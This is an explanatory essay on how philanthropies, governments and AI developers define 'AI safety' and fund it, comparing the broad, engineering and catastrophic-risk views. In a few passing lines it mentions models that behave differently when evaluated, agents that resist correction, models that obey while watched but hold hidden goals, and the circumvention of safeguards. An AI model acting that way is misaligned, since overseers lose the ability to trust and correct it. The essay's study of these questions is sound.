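# What funders, governments and AI developers mean by "AI safety", and how they coordinate funding

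## Who pays for AI safety, and why the definition matters

AI safety refers to work meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. Philanthropic foundations, governments and AI companies all fund this work, but they define it differently. The broadest definition covers any harm from an AI system, including an unfair decision about a job or a loan. Other funders use the term only for preventing very large harms from advanced AI, up to human extinction. Some governments give priority to cyberattacks and weapons, and AI developers often treat safety as a property of a product, which they check before release.

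Funders need a definition of AI safety to decide which proposals qualify, researchers need one to decide which funders to apply to, and anyone adding up the spending needs one to decide which grants to include. They often use different definitions.

### Four kinds of payer

The largest single funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a philanthropy whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest from the online grants platform Manifund, Coefficient's staff usually find grantees through their own research, but they also publish some open calls. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, relies more on open competition. It publishes a research agenda and invites proposals, which staff and outside reviewers judge.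 For 2026 it offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another. The first selection criterion it lists is fit with the agenda, so its idea of safety affects which proposals it funds.

Public money can pass through more organisations before it reaches researchers. In Canada it starts at the federal industry ministry, which launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, independently runs a research programme for the AI Safety Institute and passes grants on to university teams. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists eight projects funded this way, on subjects from Indigenous data governance to chatbots that simulate empathy.

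The British route is shorter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) opened a Challenge Fund in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. Applicants submit an expression of interest, and those shortlisted work with an AISI sponsor on a full application. AISI normally pays at the end of the project, once it has approved a final report, so the researcher's institution must cover the costs until then.

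AI companies employ their own safety researchers, and some also fund outside researchers. Leading developers do this jointly through the *AI Safety Fund* of their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The fund has made two rounds of grants and plans to spend its remaining money on narrow projects that target urgent bottlenecks. Companies can also contribute computing power instead of cash. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

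Other donors rely on someone else to choose grants. Longview Philanthropy designs giving strategies for major donors and recommends grants to them. The Astralis Foundation collects money from more than a dozen donors and spends most of it through a pooled fund with a single selection process. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, part-time recommenders assessed applications in 2026 on behalf of two donors, Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In these arrangements, the donor may never read an application, and the adviser or recommender makes many of the decisions about what counts as safety.

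The kinds of funder overlap. Moskovitz, for example, has already appeared twice, and the OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI. A company (Google DeepMind), charities and the British government's research agency ARIA all backed Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call for research on interacting AI agents, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. One research group can also have several funders, and its researchers then have to satisfy several ideas of safety at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the non-profit's supporters.

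### Terms that recur in grant calls

*Alignment* means making AI systems reliably act as their designers or users intend. A model can fail at this by learning a substitute for the intended goal, such as pleasing users instead of helping them. Some funders treat alignment as central. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, for example, cites the risk of misaligned AI as a particular reason to prepare now.

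*AI ethics* is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI in use. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* traces the field to early studies of fairness, privacy, transparency and responsibility, including work on biased and socially harmful errors in algorithms.

*AI security* covers attacks that use AI and attacks on AI itself, such as getting round the safeguards that stop a model from giving dangerous help. AISI's Challenge Fund covers both. Google Research has used similar terms differently, in a call for proposals on "AI for Privacy, Safety, and Security" that treats AI as a protection against threats from other sources. Its topics include preventing fraud and hardening computer systems.

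*Frontier AI* roughly means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that people often use the term interchangeably with "foundation model" and "generative AI". A model that was at the frontier two years ago is ordinary now, so a study of it may no longer qualify for a grant on frontier AI.

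### What a definition is for

According to the same review, the right definition depends on which of three purposes it serves. Scientists who want to build AI need a technical definition to settle, among themselves and for their funders, which research programmes and methods belong to their field. Scholars who study AI's effects need a social definition, wide enough to include the people who develop and maintain the system. Regulators need a legal definition that lets a company or a court work out whether a rule applies.

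The review is about definitions of AI, and advanced AI in particular, but its scheme also applies fairly well to AI safety. An engineer who wants to fix a model's behaviour has reason to define safety as something measurable in the model. A sociologist who studies courts will want to include the judge who relies on the model's output, and a public agency will want categories it can test for and enforce. These people can define safety differently without any of them being confused. Problems arise when one of them uses a definition made for one purpose to judge work done for another.

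Definitions in a call for proposals are most like legal definitions, even when scientists write them, because their wording determines who may apply. Calls for safety research contain both what the review calls *extending* definitions, which include things the ordinary meaning of a term might miss, and *narrowing* definitions, which expressly exclude things.

### One proposal, two calls

Suppose a sociologist and a computer scientist at a Canadian university want to audit a large language model that employers use to rank job applicants. They plan to give it pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name and check whether the rankings differ by sex or ethnicity.

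In October 2025 they could have applied under CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), which described AI safety as a "broad-ranging field" with technical and sociotechnical sides. The sociotechnical side covers the people and institutions around a machine. One of CIFAR's questions for applicants was how to audit the impact of AI predictions on algorithmic decisions, and the hiring study fits that well. But CIFAR did not mention hiring and emphasized leading-edge models, so an audit of a simple scoring program would have had a weaker case. The sociologist would have had to lead, since CIFAR required a lead applicant with expertise in the social sciences or humanities. The grant would have been at most C$70,000 a year for two years.

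The same pair's audit, as it stands, would have been ineligible for Schmidt Sciences' spring 2026 call, which offered up to $1 million in the smaller of its two tiers. The agenda behind the call, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, lists "Fairness, accountability, and bias research not tied to the questions in the agenda" among the topics the foundation would not consider.

The qualification at the end of that phrase gives our two researchers a way to fit the agenda, which includes questions about whether good behaviour in tests survives in new conditions, and about models that behave differently when they are being evaluated. The researchers could ask whether a model that ranks applicants fairly in a test still does so in a real personnel office, and could reasonably claim to be in scope. That would be a somewhat different study, so the definition affects what researchers propose as well as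 which proposals get money.

Schmidt Sciences' list of exclusions reflects a division of labour as well as a definition of safety. Besides bias, it excludes policy and governance, filters on what goes into and comes out of a model, and projects exclusively on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), for which the foundation has a separate programme. Many people would call those other areas safety work, so the exclusion of bias doesn't show that the foundation considers it unrelated to safety.

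The UK AI Safety Institute's 2024 *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* defined AI safety very broadly, as protection from "present and future harms". Yet the guidance for applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), excluded training models to be more factual as a way of tackling AI-generated misinformation, while it allowed projects that tackled the same harm by building users' trust in legitimate digital content. The programme was for work on the systems around AI models, so the exclusion doesn't necessarily show that the funder left misinformation out of its definition of AI safety.

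Grants for work on bias carry different labels. *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) describes a team that received $700,000 in AI safety funding over two years to build bias and safety benchmarks for Nigerian Pidgin, which language models often misread as toxic or offensive. In India, the government body IndiaAI selected projects on bias mitigation and algorithm auditing under the heading "Safe & Trusted AI". In October 2025, the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced another project under that heading, on gender bias in agricultural AI.

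The British government has also backed a project on AI in recruitment, which is close to the imaginary audit, but under the label of fairness. The project is listed in *AI Fairness Innovation Challenge winners announced*, from the science and technology ministry (DSIT). AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025) covers both subjects, with "Discrimination in Life Opportunities" as one theme and "Alignment and safety" as part of another.

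### Four signs of fragmentation

Differences like these may or may not do damage. The damage is usually called *fragmentation*, which is easy to allege but hard to check, so it helps to break it down into four things an outsider could observe.

The first is gaps, meaning problems that matter under at least one funder's definition but that nobody pays anyone to work on. Finding them requires comparing many funders' scope lists and grants to see what falls outside all of them, because one funder may support what another excludes. For example, Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* reported that the Canadian programme would not fund research on AI's environmental impacts, but other bodies may well do so.

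Duplication means that funders unintentionally pay for the same work, or that several sets of reviewers read essentially the same application. Joint support for one organisation is not duplication if the funders know about each other and their combined money pays for a larger programme. Deliberately repeating an experiment to check whether the result holds is not duplication either.

Some records also cannot be compared. Manifund warns that many figures in its digest are best guesses and that some money may appear in two rows, for example when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants. Labels are also inconsistent, so a search for "AI safety" grants would find the Canadian work on Pidgin but could easily miss the British work on recruitment, although both concern bias.

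Finally, research communities may be separate, in that people who work on related problems do not collaborate or read each other's work. Some funders evidently believe this happens, because they pay to change it. Joint proposals in the Singapore call could include up to S$900,000 for technical experts and up to S$300,000 for scholars in the social sciences and humanities, and CIFAR offered to introduce applicants to researchers in other disciplines. A joint application is weak evidence that these efforts work, though, since people will sign one to get a grant. Later joint papers and citations of each other's work would be better evidence.

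One sign can improve while another gets worse. A pooled fund, for example, might reduce duplicated reviewing but open a gap in what gets funded, if every funder's money now depends on one group of reviewers who all overlook the same kind of work.

### Where the parties differ

One dispute is over what to count as AI safety funding. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, an older estimate, included only research on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks. That rule probably excludes the Pidgin project, even though its funder labels it AI safety. Murdick and colleagues, whose work the Institute for Law & AI's review cites, similarly found that the definition of "AI research" affects the metrics analysts use to compare countries, and therefore which country appears to be ahead.

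The parties also differ on whether the disagreement does harm. If work on present harms and work on future disasters compete for the same money and attention, a dispute over what counts as "AI safety" could deprive one side of much of both. But funders with different definitions may together support a wider range of work than they would if they all shared one.

The remaining dispute is over what, if anything, coordinates funders. Candidates include shared taxonomies (fixed categories, with rules for placing risks, papers or grants in them), pooled funds, joint funding calls, and procedures by which several donors allocate money together. None of these obviously requires agreement about what AI safety is. For instance, the partners in the 2026 call on interacting agents had to agree only on what that call would pay for.

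## The broad view and the engineering view: safety as protection from harm

On the broad view, the hiring audit as the two Canadian researchers first planned it counts as AI safety research, because a biased ranking harms the applicants it pushes down the list. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends this view and calls it the Safety Conception. It defines a research project as part of AI safety "just in case it is aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from the development and deployment of AI systems, where "just in case" means "if and only if". The harm can be of any size and occur at any time, and the research can use any method.

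Safety engineers usually ask whether a particular system is safe enough to use, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk of harm in a stated setting. People use the broad definition to classify research projects and the engineering definition to judge systems, so someone could accept both. The two conflict when someone uses the engineering definition to decide which research counts as AI safety.

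### What people profess and what they apply

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect many AI safety researchers to agree with the Safety Conception when they hear it, but their complaint is about practice. They use the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a *manifest* concept, which people believe they are applying, and an *operative* concept, which determines how they sort cases. For example, if a foundation announced that AI safety means preventing harm from AI but turned down every proposal on privacy, its manifest concept would be broad and its operative concept narrow.

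Their evidence is a set of quotations. Researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, for example, defined machine-learning safety as research that makes the technology's adoption more beneficial, but added an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The researcher Samuel Bowman's 2022 guide to the field used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system about as capable as people across most tasks.) Selected quotations can't show how common the habit is. For funders, a more direct test is to compare what they announce with what they pay for.

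Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that bias, privacy and catastrophe belong to one field. They base this argument on which concept of AI safety it would be best to have. They want the concept to explain why the standard research topics belong together and to help reduce harm.

On the first point, they point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Work on interpretability, or on making a model robust against attack, isn't tied to any particular size of harm. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. Users can also extract personal details that the model absorbed from that text, which can harm privacy. Some commonly listed catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of political power through the undermining of democracy, are larger versions of harms that misinformation researchers already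 study.

The continuity with traditional safety engineering is weaker for AI agents that pursue their own goals. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for the harms such agents could cause, and research on biased hiring may not have one either. But a field can be coherent even if not all its topics resemble each other.

For the second job, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm they are expected to prevent. The second considers only projects about catastrophes from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The second and third communities exclude some useful projects without assessing how much harm they would prevent. Suppose two teams run similar experiments on the same current model, and only one claims that its results will carry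 over to future systems. The second community would count only that team's work as AI safety, even though both teams learned the same thing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry that a company could use a narrow definition to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

The Safety Conception excludes research on whether an AI system's power over people is legitimate and on what justice requires for people whom AI has already harmed. It includes the hiring audit, since the audit's purpose is to find and reduce harm. It might exclude a project that explains decisions to rejected applicants so that they can challenge them, if the project does nothing to prevent further bad decisions.

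They recommend that researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms publish in the same venues, and that AI companies not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They also recommend that funders be open to proposals without any mention of catastrophic or existential risk.

### A review of the published research

If the Safety Conception is right, much AI safety research should have nothing to do with catastrophe. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) checked this in *AI Safety for Everyone*, using mainly peer-reviewed papers. They searched two large databases, Web of Science and Scopus, and completed the search on 1 November 2023. Each paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, from design to removal. The search found 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential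 papers added 117 more.

They then read the titles and abstracts, followed by the full texts, and kept 383 papers. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation, or applied only to one very specific domain.

They sorted the remaining papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that becomes unreliable when some of its training data are mislabeled. Lack of monitoring came next, then misspecification, where developers misunderstand what a system should do. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contained the papers on superintelligence and existential risk, along with mathematical work on agents that resist correction. In most of the papers, researchers were trying to fix a problem. The most common approach was to develop and test algorithms, while about 10% of the papers offered theoretical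 algorithms with proofs.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that the field needs a pluralistic idea of safety. They argue that tying safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who approach the subject differently, mislead the public about the work, and create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt that AI poses such a risk. They don't want to diminish research on existential risk.

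The review is good evidence that a large body of safety research concerns ordinary failures, but poor evidence of what share of the field that research makes up. The search terms included "robust", a very common word in machine learning, but not "fair", "bias" or "privacy". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they covered few preprints and no online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place. The search is also three years old, so it misses most of the research on today's general-purpose models.

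The research covered by the review also looks more like reliability engineering than research on bias, and the review itself makes this point by comparing it with safety work in aviation and nuclear power. The review therefore supports the broad view over a catastrophe-only definition, but it supports the engineering view at least as well. Schmidt Sciences, whose 2026 call excluded most research on bias, partly funded the review through another programme.

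### Freedom from unacceptable risk

In *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024), Ibrahim Habli, a safety engineer at the University of York, defines safety as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". "Use" covers the setting, including the hardware, the people who work with the system and any staff shortage it may be covering for. "Risk" combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Whether a risk is "unacceptable" is a social judgement, which depends on who bears it and what they get in return. Nobody can be certain of "freedom" from such risk, so engineers state how confident they are and why.

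Conventional safety engineering covers harm to human health, property and the environment. Harm to health mostly means death, injury and severe psychological damage. Habli's definition isn't limited to these harms. He wants AI safety to consider social harms as well, but to build on the methods engineers developed for physical and psychological harm.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has turned the general idea into a procedure. Its standard *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), usually known as IEC 61508, covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as an automatic shut-off in a chemical plant. Engineers estimate the risk the plant poses without the shut-off and compare it with the risk people will tolerate. The gap between the two determines how reliable the shut-off has to be.

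Suppose a tank would overheat dangerously once a year without a shut-off, and the tolerable rate is one accident in 5,000 years. The shut-off may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, or 0.02% of the time. IEC 61508 groups such targets into four *safety integrity levels*. A level 1 function may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and a level 4 function 0.001% to 0.01%. The shut-off would need level 3, which covers 0.01% to 0.1%.

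The standard doesn't specify which level a given function needs, because that depends on the application. It also doesn't set how much risk people should tolerate. Johnson, in *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*, quotes the standard's definition of tolerable risk as risk "accepted in a context based on the current values of society", so even a precise calculation rests on a judgement about values.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that an engineering conception of AI safety would exclude central research, such as philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power. This is a fair objection to definitions based on the field's methods, but it doesn't apply to Habli's definition, which allows any method that helps establish whether a use of AI is acceptably safe.

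### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Some safety engineers think AI developers have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering but discarded its content. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, call this "safety revisionism" in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Their main concern is the military use of general-purpose models.

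They argue that developers now use "safety" to mean alignment, or keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. But a system can be hazardous even when it works as its designers intended. One of their examples shows this, although they use it to make a point about accuracy. The Israeli military had an algorithm that estimated how many civilians an attack might affect, using data from mobile-phone towers. It didn't account for phones that were switched off or for children who had none. Such software could meet its specification and still undercount the people in danger.

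Khlaaf and West's most precise complaint is about the *safety case*, which in safety engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Somebody has to decide what is acceptable before engineers write the argument. Khlaaf and West quote a Google DeepMind framework in which developers use a safety case to set a target for a model's robustness, which puts the steps in the wrong order. They also object to claims that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" when nobody has defined a catastrophe or said how low its probability must be.

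Khlaaf and West follow Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis, on who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Starr suggested that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of everyday risks that people already accept. In a democracy, according to Starr, experts calculate such figures and the public's representatives choose the limit. Khlaaf and West say AI developers are both calculating the figures and choosing the limit.

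The complaint about the order of steps seems right to the extent that developers claim the authority of safety engineering. "Acceptably safe" means little if the organisation making the argument can also choose what to accept. It is harder to show from changes in vocabulary that developers are taking this decision away from the public, which is the broader charge. Khlaaf and West themselves say that governments have not agreed on risk thresholds for AI, and without agreed thresholds a developer has to use its own or none.

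### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, explain the changes in the meaning of "safety" without accusing anyone. They use *concept creep*, the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of concepts to do with harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by more powerful children against less powerful ones. It now also covers new kinds of case, such as bullying among adults at work and abuse online, and milder cases, such as single or unintended acts.

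Fearnley and Habli take the engineers' meaning of safety as their starting point and find both kinds of widening in AI safety. *Horizontal* creep brings in new kinds of harm, such as racial discrimination by a hiring system or the escape of a superintelligent system from human control. *Vertical* creep lowers the threshold for harms that engineers already recognised. Safety engineers have long counted severe psychological injury as harm, for example, and some AI researchers now also count the anxiety or isolation that a social media feed causes its users. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this widening to the technology, since a chatbot that holds long personal conversations can do harm that a braking system can't.

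On this account, neither people concerned about bias nor people concerned about extinction can claim the original meaning of "safety", since both harms were added to the engineers' list. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini say the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase "AI safety". If the history starts with that phrase, extinction was included from the beginning and bias was added later.

Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the widening is good or bad overall. They expect it to help risk managers see more of the ways AI can do harm, including how one risk contributes to another. They also think safety cases could become clearer, because when "safety" might mean many things, the author has to say which harms the case covers and for whom. They count recent safety cases about existential risk as part of this development, whereas Khlaaf and West regard much the same literature as a corruption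 of the method.

The drawbacks of a broad definition include conflict within the field and that "safety" may come to mean very little. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun". Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, made a similar complaint and quoted the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants separate names for preventing extinction and for making bank loans fair. A vague term also makes it easier for a company to present a general improvement in its model as progress on safety, a practice called *safetywashing*. Fearnley and Habli's evidence of conflict is mostly statements by critics, who may not be typical.

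### Where engineers would stop

Few of these engineers want to keep the old list of harms unchanged. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, tried five possible scopes on six scenarios:

| Scope | Harms it covers | Scenarios it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Physical and psychological harm to people, and physical damage to property and the environment | A self-driving car that misreads stop signs |
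| Refined | Also social harms that end in one of those outcomes | Also health screening that works less well on dark skin |
| Direct causation | Also social harms that directly cause those outcomes | Also medical software that weakens trust in clinicians' judgement |
| Comprehensive | Also social harms that contribute indirectly | Also fake news that erodes confidence in regulators; perhaps racially biased sentencing and election misinformation |
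| Broad | All ethical, legal, social, political and economic harms | All six |

Habli and McDermid consider the traditional scope too narrow and fear that the broad one "might overwhelm current safety methodologies". They lean towards the comprehensive scope, which focuses on physical, psychological and environmental harm and treats other harms as possible causes of it. The hiring audit is most like the sentencing scenario, so it would be a doubtful case.

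*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) sets a firmer limit on what counts as safety. It would add psychological harm, including temporary distress, but not systemic harms such as discrimination or the erosion of democracy. To assess a risk, engineers need to identify it, trace its causes and estimate its likelihood. For a chatbot's abusive replies, they can draw a "bow-tie" diagram with the abusive reply in the middle, causes such as poor monitoring on the left and consequences on the right, then mark the controls that might interrupt each path. Systemic harms are harder to assess this way because they develop slowly, depend on politics and culture, and often don't appear in any single output of the model.

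They would classify discrimination as a matter of "ethical AI" and keep "safe AI" for physical and psychological harm. The British government did something similar when it funded its recruitment project as a fairness project. But their argument shows only that present methods can't handle systemic harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could reply that a field which aims to reduce harm should develop other methods.

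### Ranking proposals by harm

A funder that adopts the Safety Conception knows which proposals are eligible but still has to choose among them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose ranking every project by its merit as a way of reducing harm. Under this approach, a reviewer can no longer reject a proposal simply because it is about bias, or prefer one simply because it is about extinction. But the approach doesn't specify how to compare different harms.

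Safety engineers have long struggled to compare different kinds of harm. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter of a safety-engineering textbook, defines risk as the expected value of harm, which is roughly the sum of each possible outcome's severity multiplied by its probability. This produces a single number only if every harm can be converted into the same unit, such as money. Otherwise, it produces a list of different harms. The chapter gives an example with $30 million of property damage, ten human deaths, 500 animal deaths and 1,000 square kilometres of ruined ecosystems, but no rule for converting between them.

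Suppose a funder can afford either the hiring audit, which would prevent 2,000 unfair rejections, or a project that makes a disaster killing a million people slightly less likely. If the second project lowers the probability of the disaster by one in a million, it saves one life on average. A reduction of one in 10,000 would save 100 lives, and a reduction of one in 100 million would save a hundredth of a life. Reasonable people could defend any of these figures. Even if they agreed on one, they would still have to decide how many unfair rejections are as bad as a death.

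Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that their scheme would disadvantage research on catastrophe. They reply that this research would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented more harm. They suspect it would not come first, but they offer no estimate.

They also claim that any other way of setting priorities is likely to reduce less harm. But this follows from their stipulation that their preferred community ranks projects by expected harm reduction and its rivals don't. In practice, reviewers can only guess at expected harm reduction, so a foundation whose staff understand one kind of failure very well may do more good by concentrating on it, even if the field as a whole is broad. The Safety Conception is therefore a workable rule for what counts as AI safety research, but funders who share it still need another way to decide what to fund, and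 could make very different grants.

### A model with no fixed use

The engineering view does supply a standard, at least for systems, by comparing the risk with what people will accept. This comparison is difficult for a general-purpose model because both the risk and its acceptability depend on how people will use the model, and it has no fixed use. Habli considers risk analysis challenging but feasible for AI with a single task, and much harder for general-purpose models, partly because developers often deliberately leave the purpose unspecified. A hospital that adopts such a model can specify a purpose, but it usually can't inspect the model or the training data well enough to estimate how often things will go wrong.

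Khlaaf and West conclude that "general" safety cannot be assessed. They compare AI with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. In their view, assessors should examine specific uses, or settings where the acceptable risks are already established.

That works reasonably well when an organisation puts a model to a known use. The hospital can say who will rely on the model's summaries, which errors would hurt patients and who might catch them. It works less well for a chatbot that anyone can use for anything. The developer can list hazards, such as encouraging self-harm or helping someone to make a weapon, and can test for each one. It can't easily predict how often they will arise or what other protections will be in place, so it has no risk figure to compare with a threshold. It also can't show that its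 list is complete.

Researchers are still adapting the methods to AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews how people build safety cases for AI, partly to assemble structures that others can reuse.

A funder that took the engineering view literally would favour proposals that name a use, a harm and an acceptable level of risk. The hiring audit names a use and a harm, but the harm is to people's prospects rather than their health, property or environment. Schmidt Sciences asks whether a model's good behaviour in tests continues in new conditions. Engineers would recognise this as a question about reliability, but they can't say how reliable the model needs to be until they know what it is for.

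## The catastrophic-risk view: safety as preventing disaster from advanced AI

People who hold the catastrophic-risk view define AI safety as work on preventing very large harms from advanced AI, up to and including human extinction. They mostly worry that someone will misuse a powerful system, for example to make a biological weapon, or that humans will lose control of systems that act on their own. Safety engineers can set a tolerable accident rate for a chemical plant because people survive the accidents and learn from them, which would be impossible after human extinction.

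These worries are fairly mainstream. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 call for applications quotes a statement signed by the heads of major AI companies and some of the world's most cited AI researchers. The signatories want the world to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Someone could agree with the statement and still think "AI safety" also covers harms such as unfair loan decisions, so limiting the term to catastrophic risks needs a separate argument.

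### The case for a narrow field

Part of the argument for this work is the number of lives at stake. About eight billion people are alive, so a project that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. Many supporters also count the people who would live later if humanity survives. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an endorsement on Longview Philanthropy's home page, regrets that very little philanthropy "takes the scale of this future seriously". If future generations count, even a tiny reduction in the risk can outweigh almost any benefit to people alive now. Both calculations still depend on a guess about how much a project lowers the risk.

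The scale of extinction is a good reason to fund work on preventing it, but a weak reason to define AI safety by it. If the arithmetic is right, research on extinction would also be the top priority in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad field.

Neglect is a better reason, because money and effort usually achieve more on a problem that few people have worked on. Staff at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, write in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of transformative AI have no significant project devoted to them. ("Transformative AI" roughly means AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.) Their examples include policy work in countries that other groups have overlooked, and better written specifications of how models should behave. They blame these gaps mainly on a shortage of promising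 applications.

If that diagnosis is right, it supports specialisation, because a funder with expert staff can look for founders, while one that issues a general call for research on AI harms has to wait for them to apply. But the staff don't compare these gaps with those in research on bias or privacy, which may be just as large. Neglect also becomes a weaker reason to favour preventing catastrophe as funders put more money into it.

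The remaining argument is over how broadly to define "AI safety". Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that broadening a definition is usually foolish because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". The two problems in his example, unfair lending and extinction, do call for different thinking. A bank can compare its loan decisions across groups of applicants every month and correct any unfairness it finds. Researchers can't measure how often extinction happens, so they have to experiment on today's models and argue about what stronger ones will do. A reviewer who is good at judging one kind of evidence may be poor at judging the other.

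Albergotti makes a similar point by comparing AI safety to the work of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers from physical harm. Nobody expects that agency to also prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. In March 2024, a committee that advises the White House on AI discussed what "AI safety" should cover. One attendee feared that if it included content moderation as well as bioweapons, conservatives would come to see all of it as "woke AI".

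These are good reasons to have two names, but they don't establish which project should be called "AI safety". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned on existential risk, would rather people named their specific concern, such as deepfakes. Funders could start doing this immediately, and neither project would get the disputed name.

### How "safety" and "alignment" changed places

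Each side also claims that its definition came first. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers on AI bias, most of whom he considers scornful of extinction risk, were broadening the term to kill efforts to prevent extinction. He gave no evidence of that motive. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that academics and the trust and safety teams at technology companies had always used a broad definition, and that the British government tried to narrow it in 2023.

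The AI researcher David Krueger, who was a founding research director at the UK's AISI, remembers the term's history differently. In his account, the people who now complain that "AI safety" is too broad belong to the community that broadened it. Around 2015, he says, people worried about extinction adopted the phrase because it was broad enough to include keeping self-driving cars from crashing, which made their own concern look more respectable. The strategy worked, and researchers who weren't worried about extinction began to call their work AI safety too. Some of the original group then promoted "AI existential safety" to name their concern more specifically.

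According to Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), researchers first used "alignment" for the hard technical problem of building an AI whose goals match yours so well that you could safely hand things over to it. Most of their colleagues thought the problem was unreal or silly. Then OpenAI released GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it didn't follow instructions. To get the French for "apple", a user had to type a short list of fruits with their translations and let the model continue the pattern. The model could already translate, and researchers used alignment techniques to make it do so on request.

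When alignment suddenly became a practical matter, AI researchers began to use the word to mean getting language models to do what we want. Krueger objects that the original problem was getting them to *want* to do what we want. A model with no bad goals can fail a task because it isn't capable enough. It can also do everything people ask while they are watching and still have goals they wouldn't like.

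In 2021 Krueger considered "alignment" the more specific term for work on existential risk. More recently, a researcher assured him that they worked only on alignment and not on safety, which they considered crazier. Five years earlier, a researcher might have said the reverse. This is one well-placed person's recollection, and the dates may be wrong. A count of how researchers used the two words each year would be better evidence.

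The change matters to funders because, as Krueger argues, each confusion about "alignment" makes AI look safer than it is. A developer who calls a model aligned usually means that it seems aligned, not that anyone has proved it. The developer may also mean only that a tool follows instructions, which is much less than anyone would want from an agent with real power. An AI that is perfectly aligned with a company or a would-be dictator could still help cause a disaster. A foundation that funds "alignment" without specifying what it means may therefore be paying to make a chatbot more obedient, which its developer has commercial reasons to do anyway.

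### From the view to a grant scope

Several funders now name their programmes after the technology or the size of the danger. Coefficient Giving has a fund called Navigating Transformative AI. In 2026 EA Funds, which runs grant funds for donors in the effective altruism movement, announced a Transformative AI Fund as its Long-Term Future Fund closed. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which is also closing, supported work on "extreme risks" from emerging technologies.

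The table compares four funders, using their current programme pages and recent calls.

| Funder | What it supports | What it excludes | How it uses "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Technical research, governance and policy, training of new people, and projects that matter most if transformative AI comes soon | Governance work without major relevance to global catastrophe | As the name of its technical research |
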